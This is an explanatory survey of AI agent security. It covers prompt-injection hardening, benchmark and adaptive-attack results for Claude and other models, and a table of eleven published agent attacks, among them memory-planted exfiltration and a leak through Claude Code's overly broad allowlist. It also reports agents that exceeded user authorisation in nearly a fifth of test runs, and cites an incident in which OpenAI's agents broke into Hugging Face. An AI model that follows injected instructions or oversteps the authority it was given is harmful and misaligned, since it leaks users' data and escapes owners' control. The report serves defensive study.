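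The replies to NIST's request for information are the broadest evidence of opinion. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, found wide agreement that agents bring novel threats and that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adaptation. Respondents chose to reply, and organisations that build or secure agents had the most reason to, so the replies are not a survey of the profession. *Securing Agentic AI* similarly calls for thinking beyond conventional cybersecurity, but it relies on conventional measures around the model because nothing can yet make the model itself robust.

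On this evidence, agent security looks more like a branch of computer security than a separate discipline. But computer security offers limited help with working out new entries in Anderson's table of permissions for each task a user describes. Announcing the 2026 list, OWASP (2026) quoted Wilson as calling for enforceable controls on what AI systems can "access, decide and do". Security engineers have long experience with controls on access and action, but much less with controls on what a program decides.

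## Hardening the model: what prompt-injection tests show

The most direct way to control what an agent decides is to change the model so that it reads the stranger's email, ignores the request to forward the employee's correspondence, and carries on with the expense claim. Developers have worked on this for several years, and by late 2026 the most resistant models withstood nearly all the standard attacks. How far an agent's owner can rely on this resistance depends on what the tests measure and how many tries an attacker gets.

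### Training, instruction priority and classifiers

Developers can train a model against injection by giving it many tasks with instructions planted in the material, and rewarding outputs that finish the user's task and ignore the planted instructions. They can also teach it which instruction to follow when two conflict. The developer's system prompt ranks above the user's request, which ranks above anything in a web page, an email or a tool result.

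The runtime can help by marking which text came from outside. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft does this with a technique called spotlighting and also hardens its system prompts.

Classifiers are separate programs, often small models, that sort text into harmless content and likely injections. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model, and Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes classifiers that run at two points. The first, which the company calls probes, inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In a setting called auto mode, another classifier examines the tool calls the model requests and blocks those that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both.

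Every classifier needs a threshold. One that is too strict blocks the finance department's note telling the expense assistant how to itemise hotel bills, since that is also an instruction inside an email, while one that is too lax lets the stranger's email through. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) explains that defences at this level influence what an agent tends to do without limiting what it could do.

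### How the tests work

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulated environment for testing agents, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks involve office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask for a summary of unread emails for a team leader, while the attacker wants the user's calendar entries sent to an outside server. The testers put the attacker's text where text from outsiders would normally appear, such as in the body of an email, and the agent works on the user's task with simulated tools.

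When the agent stops, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts. If the attacker wanted money moved, the code checks whether it moved, regardless of what the agent wrote in its reply. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that this avoids relying on another language model to judge the result. This method also fits the definition of agent security as preventing prohibited effects, because a model passes if it mentions a planted instruction but doesn't act on it.

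Researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers, and CaMeL's designers also used it to test their defence, which is built around the model instead of inside it. But Debenedetti and colleagues described their own AgentDojo attacks as relatively simple, so a good score against them is weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

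The security company Gray Swan collects harder attacks by holding public competitions in red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Its Agent Red Teaming benchmark replays strong attacks against agents that use tools. An attempt succeeds if the agent takes the prohibited action specified in the scenario. Gray Swan reports the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so k = 1 represents an attacker who sends one email and k = 100 represents one who sends a hundred.

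By summer 2026, attacks in that benchmark succeeded too rarely against Claude models to tell the models apart. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark replaced it for this reason. Gray Swan created the new test with the UK AI Security Institute, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. The version in the Fable 5.1 card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and graphical computer use, in which the model looks at a screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. Gray Swan chose the attacks because they worked on many different models. They are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making unintended payments.

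These benchmarks replay fixed sets of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the attack after seeing how the target responds.

### Results from 2025 to mid-2026

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. By tuning their attacks to each defence, Nasr and colleagues got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The inventors had mainly tested against attacks designed before their defence existed, whereas a real attacker can study the defence first. Anthropic cites the paper when warning that testing against fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

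In a passage that Willison (2025) reposted in August, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks".

Gray Swan's late-2025 results for Claude Opus 4.5 fit that view. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for a single strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. Some competing models had rates as high as 92%. By May 2026, the figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were about 0.1% for one attempt and 5 to 6% for 100 adaptive attempts, according to Anthropic.

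Resistance also varied greatly with what the agent was doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% after 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

Later models did better with safeguards on. In a browser test of Claude Opus 4.8, which VentureBeat covered in May 2026, 31.5% of prompt-injection attempts succeeded against the model alone and 0.5% with safeguards. Anthropic had earlier reported success rates of 8.0% and 1.4% for Opus 4.5 as a browser agent. The two sets of figures come from different tests, so they do not show that the newer model alone was easier to attack.

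### The figures from autumn 2026

On the IPI benchmark, Anthropic reports that attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. Attacks succeeded most often in graphical computer use, at 4.1% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran these tests, and it tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may or may not have had extra safeguards switched on.

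The results for Claude Opus 5 show how much an attack success rate depends on the test. When Anthropic released the model in July, the benchmark had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%. In September, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, the rate for the same model was 4.8%. The September run also sent some requests to an older model, but Anthropic found that this did not weaken resistance on this benchmark, so most of the increase probably came from the new scenarios and attacks.

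Adaptive attackers did far better. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each one. A newer, stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With probes switched on, its success rate fell to 12.80%, but with repeated attempts it still succeeded in 36 scenarios. Anthropic calls this threat model highly permissive because real attackers rarely get to practise on their exact target, and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection.

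All of Shade's successes in that test of Fable 5.1 were against an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a separate classifier against misuse of its models for hacking, and when it flags a request to Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 answers instead. About 64% of the requests in the stronger test went to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of the attacks on these succeeded. The classifier determined which requests reached Fable 5.1, so these may have been the easier ones. But users get whichever model answers, so in this test the safeguard against hacking misuse increased their exposure to prompt injection.

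In Anthropic's own browser test, attacks by professional red teamers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards. With auto mode on, none succeeded in 110 environments with ten attempts each.

Two models released soon afterwards had uneven results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the document. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that it got worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste in. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists the handling of pasted text among the model's differences from Opus 5.

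Claude Haiku 5.5 is a cheaper model for quick, repetitive work, and can assist larger models with coding. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers. It did worse than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, again mostly in graphical computer use. If a system uses a cheaper model to read some of its input, the larger model's score does not measure the whole system's resistance to prompt injection.

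Most of these numbers are for Anthropic's models, partly because Anthropic publishes more of them. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Scores on known attacks can't be compared with results against an attacker who adapts.

### Repeated attempts and ten thousand pages

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the Opus 4.7 baseline, p is 0.001 and n is 100, which gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The measured figure was 5 to 6%.

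Rounding could explain the whole difference. A true rate of 0.055% would also round to 0.1%, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would have about a 5.4% chance of at least one success.

The attempts may also not be independent. Suppose 92 out of 100 scenarios are impossible to break and each attempt on the other eight has a 1.25% chance of success. The average over all attempts is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has broken only 5.7% of them, because most of the attempts go into scenarios where nothing works. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, should do better than the formula predicts.

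The table applies the formula to the published rates from Gray Swan's benchmarks.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

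Rounding cannot explain the gap for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. Shade's results show the same variation. An earlier version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly break every scenario, yet nine of the 40 held. But rounding can explain the gap for Fable 5.1 on the IPI benchmark. Anthropic counts five successes in 7,124 attempts, or 0.07%, and 15 independent attempts at that rate would give the measured 1.0%.

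Suppose an agent reads 10,000 hostile pages, each of which makes one attack with a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, whether or not the attempts are independent, but the spread around that average depends on whether they are. If they are independent, the chance that the agent resists every attack is about one in 22,000. If the pages are all copies of one page, the agent may well resist every copy or fail on a great many. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes.

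The Fable 5.1 count of five successes in 7,124 would mean about seven successful pages in 10,000. Because that estimate is based on only five successes, its 95% confidence interval runs from about two to 16 pages in 10,000, even if the attempts were independent. The perfect score in the browser test is similarly uncertain. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/n after n independent trials with no failures. For 1,100 attempts, that is 0.27%, or 27 pages in 10,000.

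These estimates also assume that hostile pages resemble the ones in the tests. Many real attacks will be cruder than those that won a competition, which would lower the number. An attacker who had practised on the same agent as thoroughly as the stronger Shade could raise it to more than 1,000, even with probes on.

### Judging meaning and setting boundaries

Model hardening has an advantage over any sandbox because a model can interpret what a message means. A sandbox that lets the expense assistant forward receipts will also let it forward private correspondence, unless someone has written a rule that separates the two. A well-trained model can recognise that itemising hotel bills is part of the job and that sending last month's correspondence to a stranger is not. Hardening can therefore help prevent the misuse of permitted actions, where sandboxes help least, and it also works for tasks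 that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

Progress has also been fast. On Gray Swan's tests, the success rate for a single attack attempt fell from 4.7% for Opus 4.5 to about 0.1% for Opus 4.7 in roughly half a year. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". After no attacks on the model succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder published *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

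The main objection is that a low success rate doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail. Janus blocked the document converter from writing to `.rhosts` however the malicious document was worded, and would have done so every time. Its code could have contained a mistake, but someone could have found and fixed it. A model's resistance depends on the wording, which the attacker chooses. The 0.1% is an average over a particular set of attacks. Someone who finds an attack that works can keep using it, and will then succeed far more often than 0.1% of the time.

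Some attacks also give the model little evidence to judge by. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent login credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says its model-level defences rely on what the user intends, so when the user enters the instruction, a classifier has nothing unusual to detect. The company adds that a human contractor would have done the same.

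Anthropic concludes that protection in the model can never be complete and is not enough on its own, and its products also restrict what the agent can reach. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Hardening still makes successful attacks rarer, which helps a lot when each one does limited damage. Ten successful attacks in 10,000 hostile pages might reveal some appointments if the expense assistant can only read a calendar, but they could empty an account if it can also pay invoices.

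## Eleven attacks and the case for not trusting the model

An operating system can run a program without establishing whether it is trustworthy. The kernel is designed on the assumption that any process may request anything, and it decides each request by rules the process cannot change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that engineers should treat an agent's language model the same way. Even if a model resists 999 of 1,000 malicious emails, the surrounding software still determines what happens after the one that works.

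### The model as an untrusted process

The paper appeared in May 2026 and has since been revised. In its threat model, the attacker controls part of what an agent reads, such as a document or a tool result, and wants the agent to leak data or do something the user did not intend. The model is outside the trusted computing base, and the reference monitor checks each request the model makes against the policy.

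A proxy design in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) draws this line at the tool call. It treats the model, its prompt, the text tools return and the arguments the model writes as untrusted. The expense assistant's owner could therefore trust the mail tool's code, but not the emails it returns. The platform attaches the agent's identity to each call, because an agent that supplied its own identity could escape the narrower rules meant for it.

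The May version left out hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception by the model, as AI safety problems that involve no outside attacker. That excludes much of what NIST counts as agent security. The architecture doesn't depend on the exclusion, because a monitor can block a payment whatever led the model to request it. The revised version aims to prevent prohibited effects from any cause, and it cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

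This position paper takes its evidence from eleven attacks that security researchers had already published. It offers no new system or measurements.

### Eleven attacks sorted by principle

The paper sorts the attacks by five principles. Least privilege, complete mediation and a tamper-proof trusted computing base all date from the 1970s. Secure information flow limits where data may go after a program has legitimately read it, which was Lampson's concern. The fifth principle, the "human weak link", is that designers should plan for people who misread a permission prompt, write an overly loose policy or leave a bug in the monitor.

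| Target | Result | Principles broken, according to the paper's table |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private emails leaked through a link | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin, a coding agent (exposed ports) | The attacker gained access to the agent's files | Least privilege, information flow |
| ChatGPT's memories | Later conversations went to the attacker | Tamper resistance, information flow |
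| Amp, a coding agent | The agent changed its own settings, and the attacker's code ran | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek's chat service | The attacker took over a user's account | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Command-line tools built on language models | Model output took control of the user's terminal | Complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator, a browser agent | Personal details reached the attacker's page | Information flow, human weak link |
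| Devin (secret leaks) | Stored secrets leaked | Least privilege, information flow |
| Cursor, a code editor | Repository secrets and cloud credentials leaked | Least privilege, information flow |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | Secrets left the developer's machine | Least privilege, information flow |
| Computer-use agents ("AI ClickFix") | An agent ran the attacker's commands | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

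By this table, all eleven attacks break secure information flow, six break least privilege, three break complete mediation, two break tamper resistance, and two involve the human weak link. The paper's prose differs from the table on three attacks. It adds least privilege for ChatGPT's memories, which raises that count to seven. It adds complete mediation and tamper resistance for Cursor, which raises those counts to four and three. It does not mention the human weak link for Operator, which lowers that count to one.

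The score of eleven out of eleven is less impressive than it looks. The paper counts the attack on Devin's ports as an information-flow violation because the agent accepted instructions from an unknown origin. By that standard, every indirect prompt injection is a violation. The sample is also narrow, because ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, one of the paper's authors. The counts reflect what a skilled researcher was able to break and don't measure which failures are most common in practice.

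### ChatGPT's memories and a pre-approved command

ChatGPT's Memories feature stores information about the user and brings it into later conversations. In 2024, an untrusted web page or document could get the model to save an instruction in Memories. The macOS app also contacted outside servers without asking the user. Together these flaws let an attacker receive everything the user typed in later conversations, along with ChatGPT's replies.

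According to the paper, outside text had altered a store that the system presumably trusted, the app could contact any server whether or not the task called for it, and nothing stopped private conversations from being sent to a stranger. Rehberger's own account, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* (Embrace The Red), suggests that complete mediation also failed. OpenAI had introduced a check on outside addresses in December 2023, but the check ran in the app on the user's device. The web version had it, but the iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the macOS app later shipped with the same vulnerability.

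Rehberger reported in May 2024 that web pages could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. Rehberger demonstrated the complete attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the leak in September, but web pages could still plant memories. A planted memory is a failure of the model if the model is supposed to resist malicious text, but if nobody trusts the model, the flaw is in the software that let it write to a trusted store.

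Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked developers for permission before running many commands that could send data out. It could run a list of other commands without asking, and one of these could send data to an outside server as a side effect. An instruction hidden in a code file could therefore make the agent leak secrets such as API keys, the passwords that programs use, without asking the developer. MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), attributes the flaw to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and lists no known exploitation. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4.

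In this case the software enforced its policy as written, but the policy wrongly treated a command as harmless because of its usual purpose. Lampson had doubted in 1973 that anyone could identify every channel in a complex system, and an agent with command-line access has a great many.

### Permissions that change with the task

A narrower policy would have stopped both attacks, but someone has to know how narrow to make it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An older type of access token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. A token limited to reading one repository would have prevented the attack the paper discusses. But the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the task after that may involve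 another repository.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls such policies dynamic and task-specific, and gives them as the main reason agents fit the old architecture badly. Unlike a phone app, an agent has no developer who can choose its permissions in advance.

Even a fixed task may have more than one right set of permissions. A set is minimal if it is sufficient for the task but stops being sufficient when anything is removed. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's services, had several minimal sets that authorised different operations. The figure for Google was 3.2%. The principle of least privilege does not determine which of these sets to grant, so someone has to decide which operations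 they would rather risk.

The choice also depends on the agent's plan. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally, or it can use a hosted service, which requires permission to disclose them to another company. A system that grants whatever the chosen plan requires would let the model determine how much authority it gets.

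In security terms, an agent that follows new instructions partway through a task is much like a program that loads new code while it runs. Web pages load new code constantly, and browsers have several ways to control it. The site's owner can list where scripts may come from, the browser limits the data that a third party's script can read, and a checksum can show whether a script has changed since the owner approved it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents lack the conditions for such controls, because it is hard to establish where an instruction came from and there is no equivalent of a site owner who has decided in advance which instructions belong. For example, the finance department's note about hotel bills is legitimate, but nobody had listed it as an approved instruction before the expense assistant found it.

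### A language model as the guard

The paper argues against using another language model to write these changing policies or judge each action as it comes, because that would put an unpredictable component inside the trusted computing base. Nobody has a formal specification of what such a guard model should allow after each possible sequence of events, so nobody can prove that it will apply the policy. An attacker can also write text designed to fool it.

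Like guard models, cryptographic protocols have some chance of failing, but mathematicians can bound that chance under an explicit assumption, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The problem with guard models is that nobody can bound their error rate this way, and the measured rate depends on the test cases.

The measured miss rate of Claude Code's auto mode depends heavily on the test cases. Anthropic introduced its model-based classifiers after finding that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) summarises two tests from spring 2026. The system missed 17% of the dangerous actions in Anthropic's curated set of 52, while an outside stress test found a miss rate as high as 81%. In the outside test, 36.8% of actions never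 reached the classifier, so a better classifier would not help with those.

Stacking several models helps less than multiplying their error rates suggests. If an attack gets past the agent 1% of the time and past the guard 1% of the time, independent failures would let through one attack in 10,000. If the same attacks fool both, one in 100 still gets through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that models' failures are correlated because they learn from similar data. It recommends layers that work in different ways, so that an attacker cannot defeat them all with the same trick. A second model can still help, though. Anthropic's probes blocked many of the attacks that Shade devised.

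Models may be more reliable if ordinary software tells them what to check. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested 11 model configurations on pairs of workplace tasks, with the agent authorised in one version and not in the other. The best configuration succeeded on 59.8% of the pairs. In a separate set of 12 tasks, four models scored between 30.6% and 86.1%. When the testers told them which checks to perform, without revealing whether the checks would pass, the scores rose to between 97.2% and 100%. The models could apply an authorisation rule but often did not anticipate needing one. A runtime could supply the list of checks for familiar kinds of task, but someone would still have to write it for new ones.

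### "Share only what is needed"

Even a correct policy needs a place where software can enforce it. An ordinary computer enforces different rules at different layers. The operating system's kernel controls which files a browser may write, while the browser controls which cookies it sends to which website. The kernel could not enforce the cookie rules because it cannot distinguish cookies from other data. An agent turns a user's sentence directly into tool calls, with no layer where a word such as "sensitive" has an agreed meaning. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this the semantic gap.

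Suppose the employee's company tells the expense assistant to share only what is needed for a claim. The reference monitor receives a request to submit an amount, a description and an attachment to the accounting system. An engineer can write a rule that attachments may go only to that system, and only if they come from emails matching the search for Lisbon receipts. The rule would stop the stranger's attempt to have the correspondence forwarded, but following it is not the same as sharing only what the claim needs.

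The hotel's invoice might include the employee's home address, a partner's name as the second guest, and a bar bill. The finance department may need the address for tax purposes. It doesn't need the partner's name, and it needs the bar bill only if the company pays for drinks. For a restaurant receipt, it may want the client's name, even if that name would reveal a confidential negotiation to everyone who can open the claim. The model also writes the description, so it can reword facts from any email, and a filter that looks for copied text would miss them.

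Privacy researchers describe an information flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which is appropriate to share when arranging a delivery but not when requesting product support. The monitor in the expense example can reliably identify the sender and recipient, but must interpret the text to identify the rest. People also often disagree about what violates privacy, as *Say Something Else* (2026) notes, so the company's employees may understand the rule differently.

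Leaving the decision to the agent has not worked well either. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks involving email, documents and other workplace applications. Depending on the agent, 32.5% to 94.4% of single runs leaked information in violation of the task's privacy constraints.

Information-flow control labels each piece of data with its origin or sensitivity and restricts where that data can go. But once the hotel invoice, the stranger's email and some private correspondence have all entered the model's input, nobody can tell which of them influenced a given sentence in the output. To be safe, the system has to give the output every label. Soon everything the assistant writes is labelled both confidential and untrusted, and the system must either block the claim or make an exception for it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes more precise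 tracking of labels through a model as an open problem.

The paper also sets a standard for translating a company's plain-language rules into formal policies. A policy is correct if, in every state the system can reach, it allows exactly the actions that the original rule allows. Nobody can check this directly, because the original rule is ambiguous. The paper therefore proposes agreeing on definitions first, such as which sites count as trusted, and restricting how people phrase rules so that comparisons become more reliable. It also calls for translation software to come with a measured limit on how far the policy may differ from the rule.

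Current translators are far from this standard even for ordinary workplace rules, which do not change with each task. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) used a language model to turn written access rules into code. Of the rules the system accepted, 95.3% produced code that compiled. The code passed 98.9% of the negative tests, which check that it refuses what it should, but only 82.2% of the positive tests, which check that it allows what it should. Its errors therefore tended to block legitimate requests, which is safer than allowing forbidden ones.

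Such results are only as good as the tests. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that the developers of an earlier translator, Text2NGAC, checked their five tests by planting errors in correct policies, and that the tests caught 9.2% of the errors. Asking people to review the formal rules may not help much. In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits (2026) considers a similar problem with AI-written code and expects developers who must repeatedly validate specifications to become the weak point, because many accept every change by default.

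### Whether people can read, analyse and tighten the rules

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* claims that rules outside the model have three advantages: people can interpret them, software can analyse them, and owners can tighten them without introducing new vulnerabilities.

Unlike a model's weights, which nobody can read to find out which emails it will obey, the Janus rule that lets a program use the temporary directory is readable. But Claude Code's list of safe commands was also readable, and its developers still overlooked what one command could do. Summaries of permissions can mislead as well. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* found that Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where a program can request an operation) and one that reaches 11.

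Software can analyse a formal policy that applies to a known list of actions. It could prove, for example, that no combination of the expense assistant's rules lets an attachment go outside the company. The proof covers the formal rule, not the intention behind it, and depends on an accurate description of each tool. An agent that can write its own commands has no fixed list of actions, so the analysis has to cover lower-level details, such as the files and network addresses its commands can reach.

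The claim about tightening is the strongest of the three. Let A(P) be the set of actions that policy P allows. If a new policy P′ only removes permissions, then A(P′) ⊆ A(P), so everything that was impossible before is still impossible. Training a model doesn't guarantee this, since a new version can improve against one kind of attack and get worse against another, as Claude Opus 5.5 reportedly did with pasted text. The proxy in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* has this property because an agent's policy can narrow the owner's policy but never widen it.

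The guarantee holds only if every action goes through the check and the new rule actually removes permissions. In Janus the last matching rule usually took precedence, so a refusal placed before a broader permission might have had no effect. The guarantee also covers only what an agent can do, not what it is likely to do. If the owner blocks one action, the agent may try another that is still permitted, and that one could be worse.

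Tighter restrictions can also make an agent much less useful. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under increasingly strict policies. The strictest policy allowed only listed network destinations, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrative privileges. It lowered every agent's success rate and raised every agent's costs. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 percentage points and its cost per task rose by 21.4%, while Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points but its cost per task rose by 167.3%. Seven of the tasks required something that the policy prohibited.

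Most of the additional failures were timeouts or wrong solutions, and agents seldom stopped early. The testers had not told the agents about the restrictions, so the agents discovered them only through errors. Explaining the policy might prevent some of these failures. Otherwise, the owner of a slow or unreliable agent has a reason to loosen the rules again. The attack on Cursor worked only if a developer had turned off approval prompts.

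### Whether a robust model would be enough

Some people think these complications are a reason to make the model more robust instead. System-level controls may require a redesign, slow the agent down and stop it from doing useful work, while a more robust model can simply replace the old one. The best models already resist nearly all single injection attempts in standard tests.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that "100% robustness" has no clear definition, because it would require the model to judge correctly what every user really wants. It also says that small changes in wording can make language models behave very differently, which is unacceptable when an action might delete or leak data. Writing rules requires judging intent too, since whoever writes the expense policy has to make the same judgement about the partner's name and the bar bill. But rules can make the worst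 outcomes impossible however one interprets the request. For example, a rule that expense claims can go only to the accounting system works even if nobody has decided what belongs in them.

There is also evidence that an agent immune to injection would still exceed its authority. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks, with three harnesses and two levels of reasoning effort. The agents exceeded the user's authorisation in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Ordinary task pressures caused more of these violations than malicious injections did, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce them.

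Developers can also train models against overstepping. Tu and Tu trained a small model on 1,500 tasks, rewarding it for finishing the job without using more authority than it required. The share of new tasks that the model completed properly without exceeding its authority rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. That result comes from the best of three training runs, and the trained model did no better than the original on an outside test that used the test's standard prompt. Tu and Tu conclude that such training is a useful additional layer but does not replace permission checks and sandboxes.

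This is close to the position of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which considers robustness useful but insufficient on its own. The argument first appeared, at greater length, in a December 2025 paper that covered the same eleven attacks and gave the model a larger role in the defence. It treated getting reliable guarantees from an unpredictable guard as a long-term research goal, and asked when engineers should treat a language model as a program, when as a person who makes mistakes, and when as a source of security advice. It also suggested that a model could help write the policy by asking the user about gaps in the request. The 2026 paper concentrates instead on formal policies that software can verify. The earlier suggestion may be easier to apply to the expense assistant, since the assistant could ask whether finance needs the home address before ordinary software turns the answer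 into a fixed rule.

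## Four open-source agents compared with operating systems

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, published in May 2026, Pirch and colleagues matched each part of an agent to a part of an operating system and asked which protections an operating system would have there. They then attacked four open-source agents that people already use to see which of those protections worked.

### OpenClaw and its relatives

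All four agents belong to a family that began with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that the developer Peter Steinberger started as an experiment in November 2025. According to SecurityWeek, it was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. The owner installs it on their computer and talks to it through a messaging app. By default it runs directly on that computer, so it can open the owner's files, run commands and use passwords stored there. It also starts by itself to run scheduled jobs.

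OpenClaw gains new abilities from skills, which in this family of agents can include code as well as written instructions. Anyone can download skills from ClawHub, a public repository. If the expense assistant were an OpenClaw agent, it would run on the employee's laptop, and its skill for filling in expense forms might come from a stranger.

Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. About 366,000 GitHub users had starred it by May 2026. By October the figure was over 390,000, according to ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026). A star is a bookmark, so these figures measure interest better than use. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and the project began moving to a foundation that OpenAI supports.

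*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls such agents insecure by default because a single loop combines untrusted input, autonomous action, third-party extensions and privileged access to the computer. In March, Krebs on Security (2026) described hundreds of servers exposed online, where an intruder could filter the messages the owner saw or alter the agent's replies. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported skills that carried malware, including two programs for stealing data from Macs.

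Security researchers also took an interest in OpenClaw, and the project counted 1,309 vulnerability reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. It published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Some of the rejected reports described only the agent's ability to run commands, which it was built to do. The number of published reports is a better guide to real flaws than the total, but it also depends on how many people were looking for them.

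### Matching the parts

Pirch and colleagues treat the agent as a small operating system and the model as someone using it.

| Part of the agent | Counterpart in an operating system | What the counterpart suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Untrusted user | Protections should hold whatever the model requests |
| Agent runtime | Kernel | The runtime should check requests and guard credentials |
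| Tools | System calls | Requests should go through a few narrow, fixed interfaces |
| Skills | Programs | Each skill should have only the permissions it needs |
| Context (the message list) | Working memory | Separate tasks should not share it |
| Saved memories, settings and credentials | Files on disk | Access rights should control who can read or change them |
| Gateway for incoming messages | No direct counterpart | The gateway should control who can start the agent working |

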